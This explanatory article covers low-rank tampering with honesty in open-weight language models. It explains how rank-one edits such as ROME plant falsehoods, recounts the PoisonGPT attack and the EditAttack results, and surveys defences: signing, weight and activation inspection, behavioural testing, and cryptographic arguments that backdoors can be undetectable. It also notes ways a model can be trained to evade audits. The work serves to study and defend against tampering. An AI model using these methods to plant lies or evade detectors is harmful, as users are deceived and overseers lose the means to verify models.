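# Low-rank tampering with honesty in open-weight language models and how to detect it

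## What low-rank tampering is and what honesty means in a model

Low-rank tampering is the secret alteration of a language model's parameters by an edit that can be described with far fewer numbers than the model contains. It is mainly a concern for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually download such a model from a public registry such as Hugging Face, often in a version that someone other than the original maker has modified, and build it into a product. A hostile edit could in principle make the model deceive its users on a few chosen subjects without changing its other answers. How far this is possible in practice, and which checks would catch it, depend on how these models store what they have learned.

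### Layers, directions and two ways to edit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The main parts of a layer are an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on each token separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives typical sizes. Its 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which each feed-forward block expands to 14,336 and then compresses back to 4,096.

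The parameters, or weights, are mostly the entries of matrices. A matrix W turns an incoming vector z into Wz, and some models also add a fixed vector b, the bias, to get Wz + b. The weights stay the same across inputs, while the intermediate vectors, called activations, change with each input.

Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations, though some have a different shape (the days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle). Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, describe the usual way to find such a direction. They run the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that do not, record the activations at the last token of the user's turn, average each set and subtract one average from the other. They then scale the result to length one to get the direction d.

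Once a direction d is known, one can push the model along it or remove it. Pushing adds a multiple of a fixed vector v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + mv. Removing subtracts the part of the activation that lies along d, giving h′ = h − d(dᵀh), where the number dᵀh measures how much of d the activation contains. Both are activation edits when done while the model runs. They need extra code at every use, so a person who downloads only the model file gets the model without them. A weight edit changes the numbers stored in the file, so anyone who downloads the file also gets the edit.

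An edit to a model's activations can often be easily turned into an edit to its weights. Suppose a matrix W writes Wz to the residual stream. Removing d from that contribution gives Wz − d(dᵀWz), which equals (W − ddᵀW)z. So an editor can compute W − ddᵀW once, save it in place of W, and get the same effect without extra computation when the model runs. Abliteration, the removal of a model's refusals, works this way. In the Llama model above, 65 matrices write to the residual stream (two per layer, plus the table that turns tokens into vectors), and a single vector of 4,096 numbers determines the change to all of them.

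Adding a fixed vector is a slightly different case because no matrix can do it. A matrix always sends the zero vector to zero, so, as Glass and colleagues state, a constant offset cannot go into the weight matrices. It can go into the bias instead. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that Wz + b + mv equals Wz + (b + mv), so adding a steering vector just changes the bias. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which pushed Llama models towards truthful answers, had already given a formula for doing this layer by layer, and likenneth's *honest_llama2_chat_7B* is a downloadable Llama 2 model with the intervention already in the file.

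Llama-style models usually have no biases in these layers. Raschka, who writes on how language models are built, calls their omission an empirical choice that saves a little computation: at width 4,096, a square matrix holds about 16.8 million weights and its bias only 4,096 values. Hugging Face's documentation page for the model family, *LLaMA*, lists two settings that switch biases on, both off by default. Someone who stores a steering vector as a bias in such a model therefore adds a tensor (a named block of numbers) that the standard model lacks, and has to change the model's configuration or code. The instructions for likenneth's model include allowing custom code. Changing an existing matrix adds no tensor and requires no change to the configuration or code.

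### Rank, and how it differs from the number of weights changed

Multiplying every entry of a column of numbers by every entry of a row gives a matrix of rank one. For example, the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 4, 5) give a matrix with rows (3, 4, 5) and (6, 8, 10). Five numbers determine all six entries, and the second row is twice the first. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of such column-times-row products that add up to it, and a low-rank change is one that needs only a few.

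The saving is trivial at this size, but it grows quickly with the size of the matrix. In the Llama model, the matrix that writes a feed-forward block's output to the residual stream has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or 58,720,256 entries. A rank-one change to it needs 18,432 numbers, a column of 4,096 and a row of 14,336. That is about one number for every 3,200 entries in the matrix, and roughly 0.0002% of the model's 8 billion parameters.

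LoRA, the most common method of fine-tuning with little compute, saves parameters in the same way. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the change. The owner can publish B and A separately from the model as an adapter, or add BA to W and publish only the merged weights. Xu and colleagues give general formulas for the number of parameters in different forms of edit. For the matrix above, the formulas give the following counts.

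| Change | Numbers needed | What it adds to the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| New bias | 4,096 | The same vector for every input |
| Rank-one change | 18,432 | One direction, in an amount that depends on the input |
| Rank-16 change | 294,912 | Up to sixteen directions, in amounts that depend on the input |
| Unrestricted change to matrix and bias | 58,724,352 | Any linear function of the input, plus a fixed vector |

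The second row of the table matters most for targeted deception. A rank-one change can be written as baᵀ, where b now stands for the column and aᵀ for the row. It adds the vector b, multiplied by the number aᵀz, to the layer's output. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. If aᵀz is large when the text concerns one subject and near zero otherwise, the edit has almost no effect on other subjects. A bias can't be selective in this way because it adds the same vector for every input. Whether such a row exists for a given subject has to be tested empirically.

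Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight edits, LoRA changes and steering vectors in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. For all three methods, the model's tendency towards the target concept rose steadily with strength and then levelled off. The model produced coherent, relevant text best near zero strength, and this ability declined as the edit grew stronger. An editor who wants the model to seem normal therefore has a reason to keep the edit weak, whichever method they use.

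Whether an edit is low-rank is separate from whether it is sparse, meaning that it changes few entries. A rank-one edit takes relatively few numbers to describe, but it can change every one of the matrix's 58.7 million entries, so the common description of such edits as tiny can mislead. The entry in row i and column j changes by the product of the i-th number in the edit's column and the j-th number in its row. In the 16-bit formats that most released models use, rounding will cancel some of the smallest changes, so the stored difference is only approximately of rank one. Conversely, changing only the 4,096 entries on the matrix's main diagonal, each by some non-zero amount, produces a change of rank 4,096, the highest possible.

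Real training produces changes of this second kind. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. Reinforcement learning changed only about 5–30% of the parameters by more than a small tolerance, but in the four models whose rank is reported, the average rank of the updates was over 99% of the maximum. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, changed 85–94% of the parameters.

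Hostile edits can be sparse too. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 0.0002% of the parameters of Microsoft's 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2 to make it produce a fixed marker word in response to a trigger. On eight reference prompts, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts are weak evidence that the model behaves normally elsewhere, and producing a marker word falls far short of telling a persuasive lie. The percentage is about the same as the Llama figure above, but Tanveer's is the share of weights that changed, while the Llama figure is the length of the rank-one edit's description as a share of the model's size, so a tool that counts altered weights would rate the two edits very differently.

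### Ordinary uses of the same techniques

Most people who edit models don't intend to deceive anyone. Knowledge editing, which changes single facts inside a model, began as a way to correct outdated information without retraining, and Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention removing sensitive data as another benevolent use. The method they cite most often, ROME, alters one matrix in one feed-forward block and needs only one example of the fact, while LoRA needs hundreds or more. *Inference-Time Intervention* shifted activations to make answers more truthful, and raised the combined score for true and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, an early fine-tuned Llama. Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five models to make their replies shorter, which cut the average reply from 108 tokens to 61.

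Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned their edited models in the ordinary way and found that this undid on average only 0.4% of the change to the weights. But after supervised fine-tuning, two of the five models lost most or all of their brevity. A company that fine-tunes a tampered model would therefore probably pass the edit on to its customers, though perhaps not its full effect. Benign and hostile edits can have the same mathematical form, so finding a low-rank change in a file does not show that anyone meant harm.

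### Honesty as agreement between statement and belief

Whether an edit has made a model dishonest depends on what honesty means for a model. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early study of how to read and control concepts inside models, distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one asserts what it thinks is true, even if it is mistaken.

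*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes honesty measurable. Let S be the model's statement, B its belief and T the truth. A lie is a statement S that differs from B, made with the intent that the listener accept it. Inaccuracy is a belief B that differs from T. A model can therefore hold accurate beliefs and still lie, or be honest but mistaken. The benchmark classifies evasion and the lack of any settled belief separately and does not count them as lies.

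Everything then depends on B, the model's belief. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether models believe things as people do, and avoid it by defining belief behaviourally: a model's belief is its answer to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. In practice, they ask the same question neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. This approach is also reasonable for studying tampering if we leave out intent, which is awkward to look for in an edited matrix and belongs more naturally to the person who made the edit. A test can measure whether the model's statements agree with the beliefs it shows when asked neutrally.

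Many researchers define honesty more broadly. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions that also require a model to express uncertainty and admit the limits of its knowledge. The broader definition matters here because an edit could do damage by making a model overconfident, without teaching it any particular falsehood.

### Three kinds of tampering with honesty

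An edit can change what the model believes, make it contradict what it believes, or suppress its admissions of doubt. An example from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) helps distinguish these. Cakes normally bake at about 350°F, but the tampered model gives 450°F.

If the edit has changed the model's belief, the model will use 450°F wherever the temperature matters, such as in code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Its statements match its belief, so it is honest by the definition above, and whoever planted the figure is the deceiver. A test of honesty will therefore not detect the edit, although a test of accuracy might.

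Slocum and colleagues examined whether such implanted beliefs are more than repetition, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether the model applied the falsehood in related tasks, whether it maintained the falsehood when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. Surgical edits to individual facts did poorly. A LoRA trained on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the falsehood for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, did much better. Beliefs implanted this way often survived several rounds of debate with another model that argued against them. Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge were less robust. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

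If the edit makes the model contradict its belief, the false answer appears only in certain conditions and the model keeps the underlying knowledge. It tells some users to bake a cake at 450°F but still reasons from 350°F elsewhere. This is a lie by Ren and colleagues' definition. It is easy to recognise when the falsehood depends on a trigger, such as a particular phrase, because a neutral question without the trigger brings out the belief. It is harder to recognise when the condition is the subject itself, because even neutral direct questions about cakes then activate the edit, and the measured belief is also false. Only indirect questions could reveal the older knowledge, and if they did, Ren and colleagues' procedure would classify the model as inconsistent and without a belief, rather than as lying. The gravity example is a borderline case for the same reason. The distinction remains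 useful, but drawing it for a given edited model may require more than one kind of evidence.

Tampering can also suppress a model's doubt. Asked about an obscure recipe, the edited model might confidently state a temperature when the unedited model would say it is not sure. A strict count of lies misses this because the model may have no belief that the answer contradicts, and the answer may even be correct.

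Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) show in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* that a model's expressions of doubt can depend on a small number of internal features. They gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in one of three boxes and only one box has been ruled out, so the right answer is that it *might* be in the blue box. Suppressing 20 features that drive words like "might" cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, whereas suppressing the 20 leading features for certainty left confident answers intact. In their account, the model is confident by default and doubt is a small override. If that holds more widely, doubt would be an easy target for tampering. But they edited activations, in one small model, on simple puzzles, so the result doesn't prove that a weight edit could do the same on a chosen subject.

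### Who could make the change, and what the defender holds

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns organisations that a pre-trained model may arrive already compromised. Someone could compromise it at several points between the original developer and the user.

The simplest attack is re-uploading, in which someone downloads a popular model, edits it and publishes the result. Youssef and colleagues note that such copies can carry names similar to the original's, as PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration that inserted one false fact, did. A fine-tuning supplier has a more plausible reason to publish a changed model. Youssef and colleagues describe a supplier who offers a model that summarises news well but also contains edits that favour a political view. Registries do not verify that a model is the product of the training its publisher claims and nothing else.

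An insider at the original developer can tamper with a model before release. Youssef and colleagues point out that users of proprietary models are exposed too, since employees may have access to the weights. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, a project that provides tools for signing software, considers the related case of a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. Finally, someone who controls a mirror site, a cache or the network can swap the file on its way to the user. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model when it enters a registry, when a developer selects it for an application, and when it serves as the starting point for further training. This recommendation assumes that the training infrastructure is sound, but an insider could compromise it.

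The defender's options depend largely on having a clean original, a copy of the model that is known to be untampered. Tanveer notes that a defender with a trusted copy can measure the difference directly, while one without it must rely on other signs in the weights or in the model's behaviour. Subtracting the clean parameters from the suspect ones gives the weight difference, which isolates any edit. Against a re-uploader or an intercepted download, the defender can usually get a clean original from the first publisher, and any difference is then suspicious. With a fine-tuned model, a clean copy of the base may be just as easy to find, but the difference now mixes the hostile edit with millions of legitimate changes. If the supplier ships a separate LoRA adapter, the user can at least inspect or remove it, but merging it into the weights takes that option away. Tampering by an insider is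 the hardest case for outsiders, because the official release already contains the edit and they have no earlier copy to compare it with.

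## The main views of the threat and its remedy

Researchers mostly agree that an attacker can tamper with a model, but disagree about which safeguard to trust most. A defender can combine several safeguards, and some researchers hold more than one of the views below.

### Editing is easy and registries do not check for it

Youssef and colleagues argue that model editing is a serious safety risk in its own right. They point out that working code for most editing methods is free and that open-source libraries wrap it in simple interfaces, so an attacker with little technical skill needs only a few pairs of facts. Editing also takes far fewer resources than retraining. A good edit still works when the question is rephrased, and it does not change unrelated answers.

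They call this last property stealth, meaning only that a user who asks about other things will notice nothing wrong. Someone who examines the weights might still notice a great deal, although Youssef and colleagues add that edits to a small share of the parameters are hard to detect. Users are a weak safeguard in any case, because a person who catches a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake. As a remedy, they call for the missing check on publishers' claims about training.

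They answer three objections. The first is that editing ruins models. They concede that some single edits have made a model collapse and that long series of edits make it forget, but reply that later versions of the methods fix much of this. The second is that most people use proprietary models. They agree, but point out that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations often prefer models they can run themselves, and that a journalist's readers then receive the output second-hand. The third is that models already produce bias and falsehood without being edited. Their reply, which matters most for targeted lies, is that existing checks look for systematic patterns and an edited model may not show one.

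They also concede that classifiers can already recognise some edits, but only when the defender has training examples and a list of facts to check. Their cases of misuse come from research demonstrations, which are better evidence that attackers have the opportunity to tamper with models than of how often they do so.

### Authenticate the file and its origin

One response to edits this hard to notice is to verify where a model came from instead of looking for the edits. Huynh and Hardouin reached this conclusion in *PoisonGPT*, based on an attack they carried out for the company Mithril Security. They argue that a registry cannot screen out such edits with benchmarks, because the edited model scores almost as well as the original and a stricter threshold would reject healthy models. Publishing the training code and data would not let users verify the model either, because randomness in hardware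 and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and retraining a large model costs too much. They therefore want cryptographic proof that binds a model to the data and code that produced it. They concede that the impersonation in their attack, which used a publisher's name with one letter missing, is easy to defend against. They were also promoting AICert, Mithril's own tool for supplying such proofs, so they had an interest in finding the alternatives inadequate.

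The model-signing projects offer a simpler remedy, which they have already built. A publisher signs a list of the model's files with a private key, and anyone can check that the files have not changed since. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, introduce the signing library of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and complain that registries give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), signatures completely eliminate the risk that a malicious or compromised distributor alters a model. This holds only if the consumer checks the signature.

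*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) also proposes recording each signature in a public log that nobody can rewrite. Users could then confirm that they had received the same version as everyone else, and a publisher who watched the log could spot a release it never made. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

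Advocates of signing acknowledge its limits. CoSAI states that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and tells producers to also test their models. Meiklejohn and colleagues modelled their log on one for website certificates, which exposes misconduct without guaranteeing that any entry is good. Sigstore describes trusted provenance for machine learning, rather than just signatures on finished files, as a future step.

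Authentication therefore works best against someone who re-uploads a model or intercepts a download. When the publisher is the attacker, it mainly provides accountability. Under CoSAI's scheme, consumers decide whose claims to trust and can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied.

### Tampering leaves marks that inspection can find

An edit can change a model's answers only by changing its computation. Researchers who compare weights and activations think this change has a structure that a defender can detect, even without knowing which question would trigger the lie.

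Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, hold that the main directions of the weight difference correspond to behaviours the model has newly acquired. If so, a defender doesn't need a sample of the attacker's training data, which helps against backdoors because ordinary data seldom contains their triggers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) similarly claims that training a model on a narrow subject, including to plant false facts, shifts its activations even on unrelated text, and that this shift reveals the subject.

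*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents inspecting a model's activations as a middle way between hashing its files and testing its behaviour. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies a file exactly, so it stops matching when someone legitimately converts the model to another format. Messenger considers behavioural tests slow, incomplete and easy to evade. The geometry of the activations should survive a conversion and reveal whether the model's safety training is still there.

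Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, who made the case against editing, have also studied how to detect it. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), they recover a planted answer from the edited weights alone, without a clean original. This weakens their earlier suggestion that small edits are hard to detect, at least for the editing methods they studied.

Each of these claims comes with a substantial concession. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an audit before release cannot reveal a backdoor if no text used in the audit contains the trigger, and that without the base model their results vary greatly from model to model. *Narrow Finetuning* suggests that the traces may be a form of overfitting and that broader fine-tuning might not leave them. The method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits* must first be trained on known edits. Messenger's scanner misses fine-tuning that changes a model's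 behavior without changing the geometry the scanner measures, and Messenger lists deception among the problems the scanner does not address. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, uses both weights and activations to check whether a model's refusals have been removed, but describes the audit as effective triage rather than tamper-proofing.

### Test the answers that people will rely on

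Another view is that the defender should test a model's answers, because the model harms its users through them. Ren and colleagues come close to this view by defining belief behaviourally, but they did not offer the MASK benchmark as a defence against tampering. Messenger, a critic, describes behavioural testing as the current approach to detecting models stripped of their safety training.

Critics underrate behavioural tests, which need neither a clean original model nor access to the weights. They work the same way whether a false answer comes from a rank-one edit, poisoned training data or an insider, and harmless edits don't trigger them. They can also be narrow, so a school that builds a history tutor can focus on the history its pupils will ask about.

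Researchers who inspect a model's internals also rely on its behaviour to check whether their tools work. Hurtado decides which models count as uncensored by having another model judge their replies. Zhong and Raghunathan recommend behavioural validation as the main measure of how well their method works. One model that Messenger's activation checks could not flag was easy to catch with a short set of prompts, because it complied with nearly every harmful request.

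Testing provides little evidence about how a model will answer questions that the testers didn't ask. Repeating the tests helps only partly, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. CoSAI, which wants testing alongside signatures, warns that failures in AI systems are often subtle and may call for continuous monitoring across many interactions, in addition to testing before release.

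### No inspection can rule out a well-made backdoor

The most pessimistic view comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The attacker keeps a secret key and uses it to alter an input slightly so that the model's output flips. To anyone without the key, the model looks like one with no backdoor. They describe the empirical contest between attacks and detectors as a "cat-and-mouse" game, in which catching every known backdoor gives no assurance of catching the next.

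The first of their two main results applies to any classifier, but the backdoor is hidden only from a defender who can query the model and cannot look inside it. The second holds even against a defender who reads every weight, but it covers only certain simple models, such as networks with a single hidden layer. People who download an open-weight model can read its weights, so the first result does not show that a backdoor could be hidden from them, and the second does not extend to large language models. Under either result, a defender with a clean original can still see that the file has changed, but may be unable to tell whether the change is malicious.

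Goldwasser and colleagues would rather neutralise backdoors than search for them, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) also aims to remove them without detecting them. One option is for the supplier to prove that it trained the model correctly, though Goldwasser and colleagues concede that this suits a supplier of computing power better than one hired for its expertise. Another is to add random noise to each input, but this works only if the defender can bound the size of the attacker's changes.

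Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replies that an attacker cannot get such protection by installing a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can use the same training to learn to recognise it too. Kaneko does not claim that those examples are easy to get, and excludes changes written directly into the weights. The argument therefore covers a LoRA adapter trained on poisoned labels, but not a rank-one edit computed and added directly to a weight matrix.

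### The questions in dispute

Much of the evidence for inspection comes from models whose refusals had been removed, and it applies to lying only if honesty is as easy to edit as refusal. Abliteration, which removes refusals, acts on every prompt. An edit that makes a model tell a targeted lie must leave most answers unchanged, so it may leave different traces. Youssef and colleagues treat planted falsehoods and broken refusals as products of the same tools, but a planted falsehood does not necessarily make a model dishonest.

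Authentication leaves gaps both before and after a model is published. CoSAI notes that an insider could alter a model after training but before publication, so a signature made at publication would cover the altered version. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that some producers sign their models but that enforcement during download is still manual. Many people also run quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) discusses the resulting gap between the signed model and the one in use.

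Researchers who favor inspection disagree about whether tampering can be detected without a clean copy of the original model. Youssef and colleagues recover planted answers without one, and Messenger's basic scan doesn't need one either. Hurtado's audit does, and an attacker who chooses the reference model can defeat it. Hurtado therefore wants the reference authenticated by hardware or by a hash signed by its publisher. This form of inspection would then depend on authentication and could not replace it.

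Whether a test can detect a lie about one subject depends on who chooses the questions. Huynh and Hardouin planted a falsehood about the moon landing in a model and found almost no change in its results on a benchmark of toxic language. This is good evidence against relying on general benchmarks, but little evidence about tests written by someone who knows what the model will be asked. Such a test could still miss a lie that depends on a trigger or concerns a subject the test's author had not thought of.

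Finally, a detector that catches today's public edits may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Hurtado reports that an owner with full access trained one small model to evade the audit. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that tampering with some simple models can evade detection completely, while Kaneko proves that one way of installing a backdoor can never give it cryptographic protection. Neither proof covers a low-rank edit written directly into a large language model, so for now only experiments can show how much an attacker gains from knowing how the detector works.

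## Planting a falsehood with a rank-one edit

Researchers have tested low-rank weight edits most thoroughly on single facts. Many of these tests use Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where language models store facts. ROME replaces a true answer with a false one by adding the product of a column vector and a row vector to one weight matrix. Its results are therefore direct evidence on whether a rank-one change can affect one subject without affecting others.

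### Where a model looks up a fact

Meng and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL 1,000 prompts that it could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Finally, they reran the noisy prompts with selected activations restored to their original values. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points on average. Most of this effect came from feed-forward blocks. Restoring their outputs at that token over a run of ten layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

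"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. If a block stores a fact, changing that block alone should change the answer, and the paper tested this with ROME, its rank-one editing method.

### The formula

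A feed-forward block ends with a matrix W that writes to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values. For a fact about a given subject, the key k is the vector that reaches W at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the output Wk. To plant a false fact, an editor needs a new matrix W′ that returns a chosen value v for this key and changes the outputs for all other keys as little as possible.

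To compute the key, the editor runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different random beginning, and averages the vectors that reach W. The editor then uses gradient descent to find a value v that would make the model give the false answer if the block wrote it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same sort of thing. The matrix C = KKᵀ summarises the other keys, where the columns of K are keys that the block already handles. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

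The derivation assumes that W is already the best possible store for its existing keys K and values V, in the sense that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². This implies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Minimising the same error for W′, with the added condition W′k = v, gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a column of unknown numbers (the Lagrange multipliers for the condition). Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by k and using W′k = v then determines Λ, and the result is

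W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The column v − Wk is the difference between the value the editor wants for the key k and the value the matrix returns before the edit. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, divided by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, determines how much of that difference the edit adds to the output for each input. For k, the edit adds the full difference.

In a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), the row is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The change has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). W′ maps the key (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It still maps (0, 1) to itself, because that input has no overlap with the key. But the edit also changes the output for inputs that partly overlap with the key. For example, W′ maps (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

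C reduces this kind of interference. Suppose instead that k = (1, 1) and that the second entry tends to be three times as large as the first in other keys, so C is diagonal with entries 1 and 9. After division, the row is (0.9, 0.1). If C were the identity, the row would be (0.5, 0.5). Both rows produce the full change for k, but for the input (0, 1) the first produces a tenth of the change and the second produces half. The formula gives more weight to the entries of k that tend to be small in other subjects' keys. It can't separate two subjects whose keys are nearly the same.

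Two later methods build on this one. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once by solving for all the new keys together and spreading the change over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the change to directions that a large sample of existing keys does not use, so in theory the layer's output for those keys stays exactly the same. Defenders can also use the algebra, as Youssef and colleagues do to identify an edited layer from the rank-one form of the change.

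### What one edit achieves

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements chosen to be improbable under the model before editing. They tried 2,000 of these on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% of rephrased prompts. In prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct, that answer was the more probable one 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing. ROME was much more selective than ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, which planted the falsehoods just as reliably but left the correct answer more probable in only 10.3% of the neighbouring prompts.

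The edit also affects longer passages the model writes. Pierre Curie was a physicist, but after Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place him in medicine, it wrote that he had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. The edit did not include those details. Meng and colleagues give the model's filling in of plausible details as one reason not to treat language models as an authoritative source of facts. The edit did not change how the model described Robert Millikan, another physicist. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the planted fact than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

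### PoisonGPT

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to demonstrate an attack. They downloaded GPT-J-6B from the Hugging Face page of EleutherAI, the research group that made it, and edited one fact, replacing Neil Armstrong with Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". In their scenario, a school uses this copy for a history chatbot, which gives a pupil a false answer about who first set foot on the moon but answers another question correctly.

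On ToxiGen, their toxic-language benchmark, the original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy. After they publicly described the edited model as malicious, Hugging Face disabled the repository, and they moved the model to a page under their own company's name.

The demonstration shows that someone could easily edit a fact and publish the model under a misleading name. It offers much weaker evidence that the edit was precise. Huynh and Hardouin state that the model works accurately on every prompt except the target, but they support this with only one correct answer and one benchmark unrelated to history. In the CounterFact results for the same model and method, scores on neighbouring facts fell by about four points, which suggests that a test on the history of spaceflight might have found some damage. Huynh and Hardouin also do not report how many users mistook the model for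 the real one.

### Common and obscure falsehoods

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks more systematically in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, published at AAAI in 2026. Their dataset, EditAttack, includes common falsehoods that contradict everyday knowledge, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". It also includes obscure ones that use technical terms from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine or physics, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination" (osteoblasts are cells that build bone, and myelination is the insulation of nerve fibres). They counted how often each edited model gave the planted answer to a direct question, to a rephrased question and to one that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

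The table shows the ROME results as percentages. Before the edits, no model gave the false answer to more than 5% of the direct questions.

| Model | Common: direct | Common: rephrased | Common: other name | Obscure: direct | Obscure: rephrased | Obscure: other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
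| Alpaca 7B | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |

These rates are well below those on CounterFact, partly because the tests differ. Meng and colleagues tested whether the false answer was more probable than the true one. Chen and colleagues checked whether the model's reply matched the false answer, which is a stricter test and closer to what a user would see. On that test, the model often didn't give the false answer when the question was rephrased.

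Chen and colleagues conclude that common falsehoods are easier to plant than obscure ones. For ROME, the averages over the five models only partly support this. Direct questions brought out 74% of the common falsehoods and 65% of the obscure ones, while rephrased questions brought out 49% and 48%. The gap was much larger for questions that used another name for the subject, which brought out 50% of the common falsehoods and 16% of the obscure ones. The models may not know that two technical terms mean the same thing, in which case an edit made using one term would not affect answers about the other.

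Chen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning one layer, which beat ROME in most of the reported results on Llama 3 8B but did much worse on both Mistral models. Their most successful method overall was to put the falsehood in the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so the falsehood isn't stored in the model file, and the method's success isn't evidence that downloaded models are risky.

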